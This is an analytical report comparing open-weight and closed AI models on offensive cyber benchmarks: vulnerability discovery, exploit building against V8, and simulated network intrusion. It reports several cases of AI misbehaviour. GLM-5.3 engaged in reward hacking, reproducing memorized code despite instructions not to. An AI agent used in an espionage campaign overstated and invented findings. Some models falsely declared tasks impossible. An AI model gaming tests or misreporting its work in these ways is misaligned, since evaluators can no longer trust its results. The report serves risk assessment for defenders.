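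AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months also includes results from its cyber ranges, on which GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and many more short tasks. It also doesn't know whether models stalled on the ranges because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

The two institutes used different tasks, budgets and scoring, so their agreement on Opus 4.6 is the firmest result in the record. But it applies only to abilities that closed models had by February 2026. AISI warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

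The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* goes further than these results allow, because GLM-5.2 had not caught the frontier, at least in cyber. The article quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, who argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". That argument doesn't depend on open-weight models having caught up, because a model four months behind can still be dangerous.

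Kimi K3 still trailed the top American models in July. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while those models averaged 76.2%, Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The comparison models are unnamed, so the gap in scores can't be converted into a lag in months.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

The most recent cyber estimate, from October 2026, uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the cyber version of its general index. Its benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, include AISI's short tasks and ranges, ExploitBench, Cybench and two sets of results from Lyptus. The index is therefore partly a re-analysis of the tests already described.

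Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models with a score of 160. The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score 171. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry puts the open-weight lag at six to seven months.

This figure appears to run to October, when Epoch AI published it, rather than to the day Z.ai released the weights. The table shows both ways of counting for the closed models with the nearest scores, assuming Z.ai released the weights on 28 August as planned.

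| Closed model | First released | Cyber ECI | Months before GLM-5.3's weights | Months before 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 157 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 165 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 162 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

Mythos Preview, the first of these models to score at least 160, was six and a half months old by late October. It was 4.7 months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and this second figure is the one comparable with the results for GLM-5.2.

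The open-weight frontier's lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. For defenders, the lag at release matters more than the later figure.

Neither figure is very precise. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. In June Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier cyber trend, with a 90% confidence range of 3 to 13 months. That estimate measures something different from the open-weight lag, but it comes from the same index, and its range suggests how uncertain Epoch AI's conversion of cyber scores into time is. A one-month difference between two cyber estimates probably means very little.

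### Cyber lag and general lag

Epoch AI puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, longer than the general lag, which it found averaged four months between January and May 2026. This suggests that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in most other areas. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests the opposite, because the model matched a closed model from February in cyber but overall matched only a December one.

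Most of the difference Epoch AI reports between the general and cyber figures probably comes from how it counted. The general figure rises to six months under Epoch AI's stricter rule for when one model matches another. It is also an average over several months, while the cyber figure is for a single point in time, about two months after the leading open-weight model came out.

The two lags look much more alike when compared by release date. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models of spring 2026, came out on 20 April with a general score of 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. On the cyber index, GLM-5.3 was 4.7 months behind by the same calculation.

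Counting rules can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI tested the same open-weight model in the same month for both scales. One likely cause is that CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which counts towards the overall scale but not the cyber one. Practice on the public cyber tests may also have helped GLM-5.2, but AISI also matched the model to Opus 4.6 on AISI's own tasks, so practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

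DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern. CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI found a five-month lag on short cyber tasks. But it did much worse on AISI's cyber ranges, where it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber.

Lags in general capability also vary between models by as much as they differ from lags in cyber capability. Using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, whose scores stay comparable over the years, Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at its release and that Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model from December 2026, was 175 days behind.

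The evidence for a difference between the cyber lag and the general lag is stronger for 2025. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days (a little over four months) behind on Raschka's measure, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average general lag at three months. AISI's internal estimate of the cyber lag for that year's models was 6 to 10 months. The testers used different rules, but their figures differ enough that open-weight models were probably further behind in cyber than in general capability that year. By mid-2026 the two lags look roughly equal, at about four to six months when the weights are released.

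The lags in general ability and hacking ability may diverge again because developers can choose how much hacking ability to put into a model. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model leads open-weight models in general ability and trailed the frontier by about two months at release. Using that lag to estimate open-weight hacking ability would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Defenders need a separate cyber measurement for each leading model, including models that rank lower in general ability.

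### All the estimates

Lags marked "from dates" come from subtracting release dates. The others are the testers' own figures, with days converted to months.

| Ability | Tester and date | Tasks | Open-weight model | Closed model matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | 15 disclosed vulnerabilities | Several | None; all scored below GPT-4 | Probably over 12, from dates |
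| Cyber | AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber tasks | Models from January to September 2025 | Not named | 6 to 10 |
| Cyber | CAISI, November 2025 | CVE-Bench and Cybench | Kimi K2 Thinking | None; scored below Claude Opus 4 | Over 5.5, from dates |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 tasks, time horizons | GLM-5 | Probably a trend line | 5.7 |
| Cyber | CAISI, July 2026 | Mainly ExploitBench and CTF-Archive | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3, from dates |
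| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Cyber | Barry, October 2026 | About 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in score | 6 to 7 in October; about 4.7 at release, from dates |
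| General | Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General index | Best at each date | Varies | 3 on average |
| General | CAISI, April 2026 | Several subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not named | About 8 |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best at each date | Varies | 4 on average; 6 by best estimates |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6.1, from dates |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3 | Not named | 3.1 at release |
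| General | Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 at release |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 5.7 at release |

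## The lag at each stage: discovery, triage, exploit development and intrusion

Barry's figure of six to seven months averages over several kinds of work, and the lag of open-weight models varies among them. In August 2026 the best open-weight model matched closed models at reproducing known flaws, according to its developer's figures, but was still clearly behind at turning flaws into exploits. AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on simulated networks than on short tasks. The main benchmarks do not compare open-weight and closed models on triage, which matters mostly to defenders.

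### Discovery

To find a flaw, a model has to read a lot of code, suspect a particular part of it and show that the suspicion is right. CyberGym, a benchmark on which Anthropic, Moonshot and Z.ai have all reported scores, mainly tests the last step. It contains 1,507 flaws already fixed in 188 open-source projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *CyberGym*, 2025). For each one, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It must then write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

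The description gives the model much of what it would otherwise have to discover. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, it succeeded on about 9% of the flaws with the description and only 3.5% without it. Even without the description, a model that finds a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind fails the task. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, almost all in C and C++ programs. It leaves out logic mistakes, weak cryptography and everything that happens after a flaw is found. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), adds the later work, including writing the patch.

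Open-weight models have improved quickly on this test. In 2025 GPT-5 had the best score, 22%, and three small open-weight models trained for programming solved 2% of the tasks or fewer. The article *GLM-5.3* lists later scores that Z.ai submitted to the public leaderboard: 23.5% for GLM-4.7, 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced 84.5% for GLM-5.3, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These three scores are a tie, because chance alone can easily move a score by a point on a test of 1,507 tasks.

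The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because comparisons on CyberGym often mix different set-ups. For example, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compares closed developers' own figures with results for open-weight models that its team ran in a single harness with no fixed turn limit. Wang and colleagues had stopped each attempt after 100 steps, so some of the rise since 2025 may come from longer runs. All the flaws were also public by April 2025, so newer models may have seen the fixes in training. Wang and colleagues checked for this in four models from 2025 and found no significant difference in results between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. That check can't be done on a model whose training data ends after all the flaws were disclosed.

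Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by having two closed models look for flaws in current software from 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Since GPT-5 was also better at reproducing known flaws, they consider CyberGym a reliable guide to real discovery. Two models are weak evidence for that, and neither was open-weight. CyberGym therefore shows that open-weight models have caught up at reproducing described flaws, but it can't show that they have caught up at finding new ones.

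### Triage

The benchmarks behind the lag estimates don't grade triage, so there is no figure in months for how far open-weight models are behind.

CyberGym gives some idea of the workload. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the models wrote 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions of programs. Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. They traced the causes by hand, removed duplicates, and were left with 9 zero-days.

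That is 84 crashes for each zero-day. *GLM-5.3* recommends using this ratio to plan how much triage a team will face, but it is probably much too high. The researchers eliminated most of the 759 inputs by running them on newer software, which can be automated. People only had to examine the remaining 35, or about four for each zero-day. The search of current software produced even fewer crashes per real flaw, with 16 crashes for GPT-4.1's 7 flaws and 56 for GPT-5's 22. GPT-5 found about three times as many flaws, but the share of its crashes that turned out to be new flaws was no higher, so people had more crashes to sort through.

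These crashes are also easy to check, because each one proves that something went wrong. A written report without an input that triggers the bug takes longer to check. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check them by hand.

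Open-weight models can also underestimate a flaw. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two of them known flaws to exploit. In 83% of its longer runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at some point that a result it had not yet achieved was impossible. In the cases the researchers compared, it later achieved that result about 11% of the time. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the figure was 14%. A maintainer who trusted these judgements would give some serious flaws too low a priority. The researchers did not test closed models in the same way, so the result does not show which kind of model is better at triage.

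### Exploit development

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of building an exploit into 16 milestones and tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. V8 is a hard target. For each of these flaws, Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit an exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution (ACE).

The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. The milestones progress from reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw to controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, then outside it, then controlling the program, and finally achieving ACE. An automatic grader checks most of the higher milestones with new random values each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

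Lee and Brumley published results for nine models in May 2026. For six of those models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Type | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
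| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The open-weight models fell further behind at each higher level. Kimi K2.6 triggered two-thirds as many flaws as Claude Opus 4.7, but it never gained control of memory, which Opus 4.7 did on 12 flaws. Almost every closed model also struggled at the highest level, arbitrary code execution (ACE). GPT-5.5 achieved ACE on a single flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own harness. In May, the lag in ACE was therefore a lag behind one model, which most people could not use.

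That had changed by July, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, less than half the average of the leading American models but above GLM-5.2's 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve ACE on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20.

The score counts all 16 milestones equally, and five of them are for reaching and triggering the flaw. A model that earned only those five on every task would score 31%, so a score of 32% doesn't necessarily mean a model is a third of the way to a full exploit. Kimi K3 could therefore score higher than GLM-5.2 without getting much closer to ACE. Small differences in the score are also unreliable. In a separate assessment published the same month, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark, three points lower.

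When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, 3.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the lag in ACE was still open. It ended soon afterwards with GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could build complete exploits. However, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures.

ExploitBench covers only one program, and Lee and Brumley warn against treating its scores as a success rate for real attacks. An attacker might not know which version the victim is running and may also have to get past security software, but the benchmark tests neither of these difficulties.

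### Intrusion

An attacker who has broken into one machine usually wants something stored on another. AISI tests this stage with a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial access to data theft, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

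On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

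AISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

Kimi K3's lag on the range is harder to state in months, because the joint assessment doesn't name an older closed model that also averaged 17 steps. Kimi K3 had caught up by July if one complete run is enough, but not if a model has to succeed in most of its attempts.

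GLM-5.3 has since completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular used its own scenarios, so the result can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's.

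All the results on The Last Ones come from a network with no defenders. The range deliberately includes a route to the data, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. This matters because Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The range can't show whether open-weight models are noisier than closed ones.

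### Small differences over 32 steps

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting past each step, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones:

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

0.93³² ≈ 0.10

Two models that succeed at 98% and 93% of steps would look almost equally good on any single step, but the first would complete about half of its attacks and the second only a tenth. The actual results are similar. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which corresponds to about 93% per step, and the best closed models succeeded in six or seven, which corresponds to 98% to 99%.

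The formula fails another check, so it is only a rough guide. With a 93% chance of success at each step, a model would complete about 12 steps on average before failing, and with a 98% chance it would complete about 23. Kimi K3 averaged 17 and the leading American models 28.5. Both figures are higher than the formula predicts, so the failures were probably concentrated in the later steps. This fits TechInformed's account that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

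The calculation helps to explain why the gap in completed attacks is so wide, but it doesn't directly explain why GLM-5.2's lag was four months on short tasks and almost seven on the range. If GLM-5.2 were exactly as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, the two would do equally well over 32 steps. However, 70 short tasks are too few to detect a difference of two or three percentage points, which can become visible over a long attack. A model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete 19% of its 32-step attacks, twice as many as one with a 93% chance.

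The same arithmetic means that the lag in complete attacks could close suddenly. An open-weight model whose success rate per step rose from 93% to 98% would score only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it would complete half of its attacks instead of one in ten.

### Why the lag differs between stages

Chance can't account for the gap in ACE. If Kimi K3 could exploit one V8 flaw in ten, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing on all 41. Chance matters much more on the range, where one complete run in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is behind, but it comes from a single simulated network. AISI saw broadly similar results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on its few other ranges. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentCyberRange*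 that researchers have limited access to open, reproducible ranges with several machines, so outsiders can do little to add to this evidence.

Some of the difference probably comes from what developers train their models to do. A computer can check whether an input crashes a program, so tasks like CyberGym's suit reinforcement learning. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored almost twice as high on CyberGym as GLM-5, which was released six months earlier. But computers can also grade exploits, and Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that developers could use it for training. The longer lag in exploit development may not last if training targets are its main cause.

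It is harder to tell whether open-weight models lack security skill or just give up too soon, but Lee and Brumley favour the first explanation. In their tests, models got stuck with very different numbers of turns left, whereas most failures would have come near the 300-turn limit if the models had been short of turns. Prompting models to continue also made little difference to the open-weight ones. Kimi K2.6 gained control of memory on three flaws instead of none, GLM-5.1 did not improve at that level, and neither escaped the sandbox.

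The results from Kang and colleagues complicate this. They tested models on the 21 ExploitBench flaws on which Mythos Preview had achieved ACE, with a limit of 2,000 turns. When MiMo-V2.6-Pro was free to stop early, it scored 32.4% and never achieved ACE. With a harness that kept it working, it scored 67.0% and achieved ACE on five of the flaws. With the same harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 25.3% to 51.8%, and the model achieved ACE on two. Across the full benchmark, models stopped before reaching the turn limit in more than 90% of the runs in which they were free to do so.

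A model that stops early may still have the skill to go further, in which case a test that ends there will underestimate the model and overstate its lag. CAISI's set-up prompted GLM-5.2 to continue when it stopped, so quitting early doesn't explain that model's low score. The 300-turn limit might.

More time doesn't remove the gap, though. When simply prompted to continue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It also gained about half as much on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had failed on as on the other 21. Mythos Preview scored 91.1% on those 21 flaws in just 300 turns. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, less than MiMo in its longer runs, but Kang and colleagues did not give either closed model 2,000 turns, which might have raised both scores. MiMo and DeepSeek probably lack some of the skill as well as the persistence.

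An attacker has no 300-turn limit and may care more about cost. MiMo's long runs cost about $15 each, while Lee and Brumley's runs with the closed model Mythos Preview averaged $204, or about fourteen times as much. Comparing models at an equal number of turns may therefore overstate how far an open-weight model trails for an attacker with a fixed budget.

At the intrusion stage, the NCSC found that models did much worse in parts of an attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering, which suggests they lack some skills. They also struggled to manage several processes at once, which suggests they have trouble running a long operation. Either weakness could have stopped GLM-5.2 at step 11. Starting the model just before that step, with the earlier work done and a full token budget, would help show which one did. If it still failed, the step itself would probably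 be too hard for it.

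## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: one capability timed

In the spring of 2026, almost no model could build a complete browser exploit without human help, which makes it unusually easy to pinpoint when models gained this ability. Fasano and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits end to end on its own. GLM-5.3 appears to be the first open-weight model to do so within ExploitBench's usual limit of 300 turns. Z.ai announced it 4.2 months after the Mythos Preview announcement and published the weights about 4.7 months after that same announcement.

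"Complete" has a limited meaning here because most of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, which runs Chrome's V8 engine by itself. A real browser puts more protections around V8, so taking over the engine does not give an attacker the whole machine. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute made this point about its own tests of GLM-5.3.

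### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would use the two weeks before releasing the weights to test and strengthen its security controls, Axios reports.

Later reports are consistent with the planned release date of 28 August. AsiaOne places the launch in August, after the two-week delay, and Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* says the weights had been open for more than a month by 6 October. If the release slipped to 31 August, the lag would be only a tenth of a month longer.

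Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. The first two protections depend on Z.ai running the model, so a downloaded copy keeps only the training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai justified publishing the model by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too. It also offered to have a GLM model scan maintainers' public code for bugs.

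Outside testers found that the safeguards in the released model did little to limit misuse.

### Z.ai's own scores

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, tying with the best American models, but was well behind them at building exploits. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for ExploitBench and for ExploitGym, a larger exploit-building benchmark from which Z.ai used 869 tasks.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved, 2-hour limit | ExploitGym tasks solved, 6-hour limit |
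|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

The card's heading for the Anthropic model is Fable 5, while some news reports call it Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled it on ExploitGym. But the extra four hours on ExploitGym raised the American models' totals by about 36% and GLM-5.3's by 24%, so a short time limit makes the gap look smaller. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at reviewing code and finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

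### Tests by CAISI and Japan's institute

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 out of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw. Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% also combines three attempts, so the company doesn't seem to have exaggerated the model's score. CAISI put the model around four months behind leading American systems, AsiaOne reports.

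Japan's institute nearly missed the capability. On 2 October it reported that advanced exploit building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2 for that report, although GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for about five weeks. When the institute tested GLM-5.3, the model at first scored 0.61 points out of 16, lower than GLM-5.2's 2.80.

GLM-5.3 had scored low in the first run because, according to the logs, it never submitted anything to the grader on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three harness settings for the model's reasoning at the same time, including whether the harness passed earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in the institute's comparison. With one attempt at each flaw, GLM-5.2 never achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE), while GLM-5.3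 achieved it on seven flaws. A tester who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that open-weight models still couldn't do this.

The run cost an estimated $679 for all 41 flaws, or about $17 each, whereas Lee and Brumley's runs with Mythos Preview had averaged $204.

All 41 flaws were already public, and 日本時事新聞 reports the institute's warning that GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses, fixes or even exploits for them in training. The results therefore don't show that it could exploit a new flaw. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for its improvement over GLM-5.2, because the two share a base model and so had the same pretraining data. Post-training would have had to add the answers or make them easier to recall.

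### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's direct comparison, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. The total fits ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Two equally good models would often differ by six successes by chance, so the test doesn't show that either is better.

The result for GLM-5.3 agrees with the Japanese one. A success rate of 12% would give five successes on average from one attempt at each of 41 flaws, and the institute saw seven.

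The result for Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with earlier data. In Lee and Brumley's tests, it achieved ACE on 18 flaws in at least one of three runs, so at least 18 of its 123 runs (15%) succeeded. The true rate was probably a good deal higher, because 15% would mean that it never succeeded twice on the same flaw. Anthropic may have used a stricter definition of a working exploit, or a setup that brought out less of the model's ability. In either case, the near-tie might not appear under Lee and Brumley's conditions.

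Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own strongest cyber models, so evidence that an unrestricted rival is dangerous supports its policy. But it had little commercial reason to show a cheaper model almost matching Mythos Preview, and CAISI's results broadly agree with Anthropic's. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag points to mid-April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared, if counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, or to late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, if counted from the release of the weights. However, the estimate covers more cyber skills than exploit building, so it is better evidence that GLM-5.3 is comparable to an April model overall than that it exactly equals one at building exploits.

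### Irregular's attack scenarios

Irregular tested GLM-5.3's released weights on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed, as well as complete individual steps. It refused none of the scenarios but completed only three. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

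Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 would be eight or nine months behind at this kind of attack if it had reached only the start of that progression, and less far behind if it matched a later model.

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used a remembered version of the code. A model that remembers the original can find an inserted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. The tests did not prohibit using remembered code, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too.

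In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, which means breaking a test's rules to get the result it rewards. This behavior makes GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws less trustworthy, at least on well-known code. The ACE results are less exposed to the problem because ExploitBench's grader runs each exploit and checks what it does, though remembered exploits could still help a model pass.

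### The lag by date

Each row of the table counts from 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3; selected partners get access | 14 August | 129 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights (planned date) | 28 August | 143 | 4.7 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment | 17 September | 163 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic publishes its comparison | 29 September | 175 | 5.7 |
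| Epoch AI publishes its cyber estimate | 23 October | 199 | 6.5 |

The 4.7-month figure is the best one for an attacker who needed a downloadable model. Defenders got CAISI's assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, although they already had a warning in August from Z.ai's own scores.

The start and end dates of this interval are both debatable. Anthropic said on 7 April that Mythos Preview had already spent a few weeks finding vulnerabilities, so counting from its first internal use would lengthen the lag by at least that much. The end date may be too late, because MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also achieved ACE in Kang and colleagues' 2,000-turn runs. People prepared to run models for that long may not have needed to wait for GLM-5.3.

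The lag also depends on how good an open-weight model has to be to count as a match for Mythos Preview. If a few complete exploits are enough, GLM-5.3 clearly qualifies, and the lag is 4.7 months. If the model has to succeed as often as Mythos Preview, the evidence that GLM-5.3 qualifies comes mostly from Anthropic's comparison. If Mythos Preview proved much more reliable in a better set-up, GLM-5.3 would not have matched its success rate in August.

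### How this fits Epoch AI's six to seven months

Barry's estimate of six to seven months is longer than 4.7 months mostly because it appears to run to October rather than to the release of the weights.

GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but far behind the best closed models, because the frontier had advanced since Mythos Preview. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 was already 24 points ahead of it on ExploitBench. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were 11 points ahead of it on Epoch AI's cyber index.

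GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on the index, but the two were almost level in Anthropic's test. The index combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's test covers one ability, probably on one program. A model can match Mythos Preview at exploiting V8 and still be weaker at other work, such as moving through a network. GLM-5.2 was uneven in this way in AISI's tests, and Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 may be too.

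Open-weight models have not caught up with Mythos 5. Z.ai listed its score on 14 August, and ten weeks later GLM-5.3 was still the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.

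## Repeated attempts and automatic checking of results

In most measurements of the lag, every model gets the same number of tries. Someone with a cheap model can give it many more, and for some kinds of bug finding this is enough to match a stronger model. This works only if there is a quick and reliable way to tell which tries succeeded.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has the same chance p of finding a particular flaw on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails on all of k tries is (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is:

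1 − (1 − p)^k

A weak model that finds a flaw on 2% of tries has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in 100 tries, while a strong model that finds it on 30% of tries needs only six tries to reach about the same chance (88%).

If tries are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time is about as likely to solve a task in 100 tries as a model that succeeds 30% of the time is in six. Which is cheaper depends on the price per try. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, 100 tries with DeepSeek cost $28 and six with Opus cost $75. This comparison is only illustrative, because nobody measured success rates of 2% and 30% for these models, and a failed try at a hard task probably uses more tokens than a success at an easy one.

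Other open-weight models have a much smaller price advantage. AISI put the cost per attempt at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6, so 100 attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $612, compared with $91 for six with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts with a weaker model save money only if its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate.

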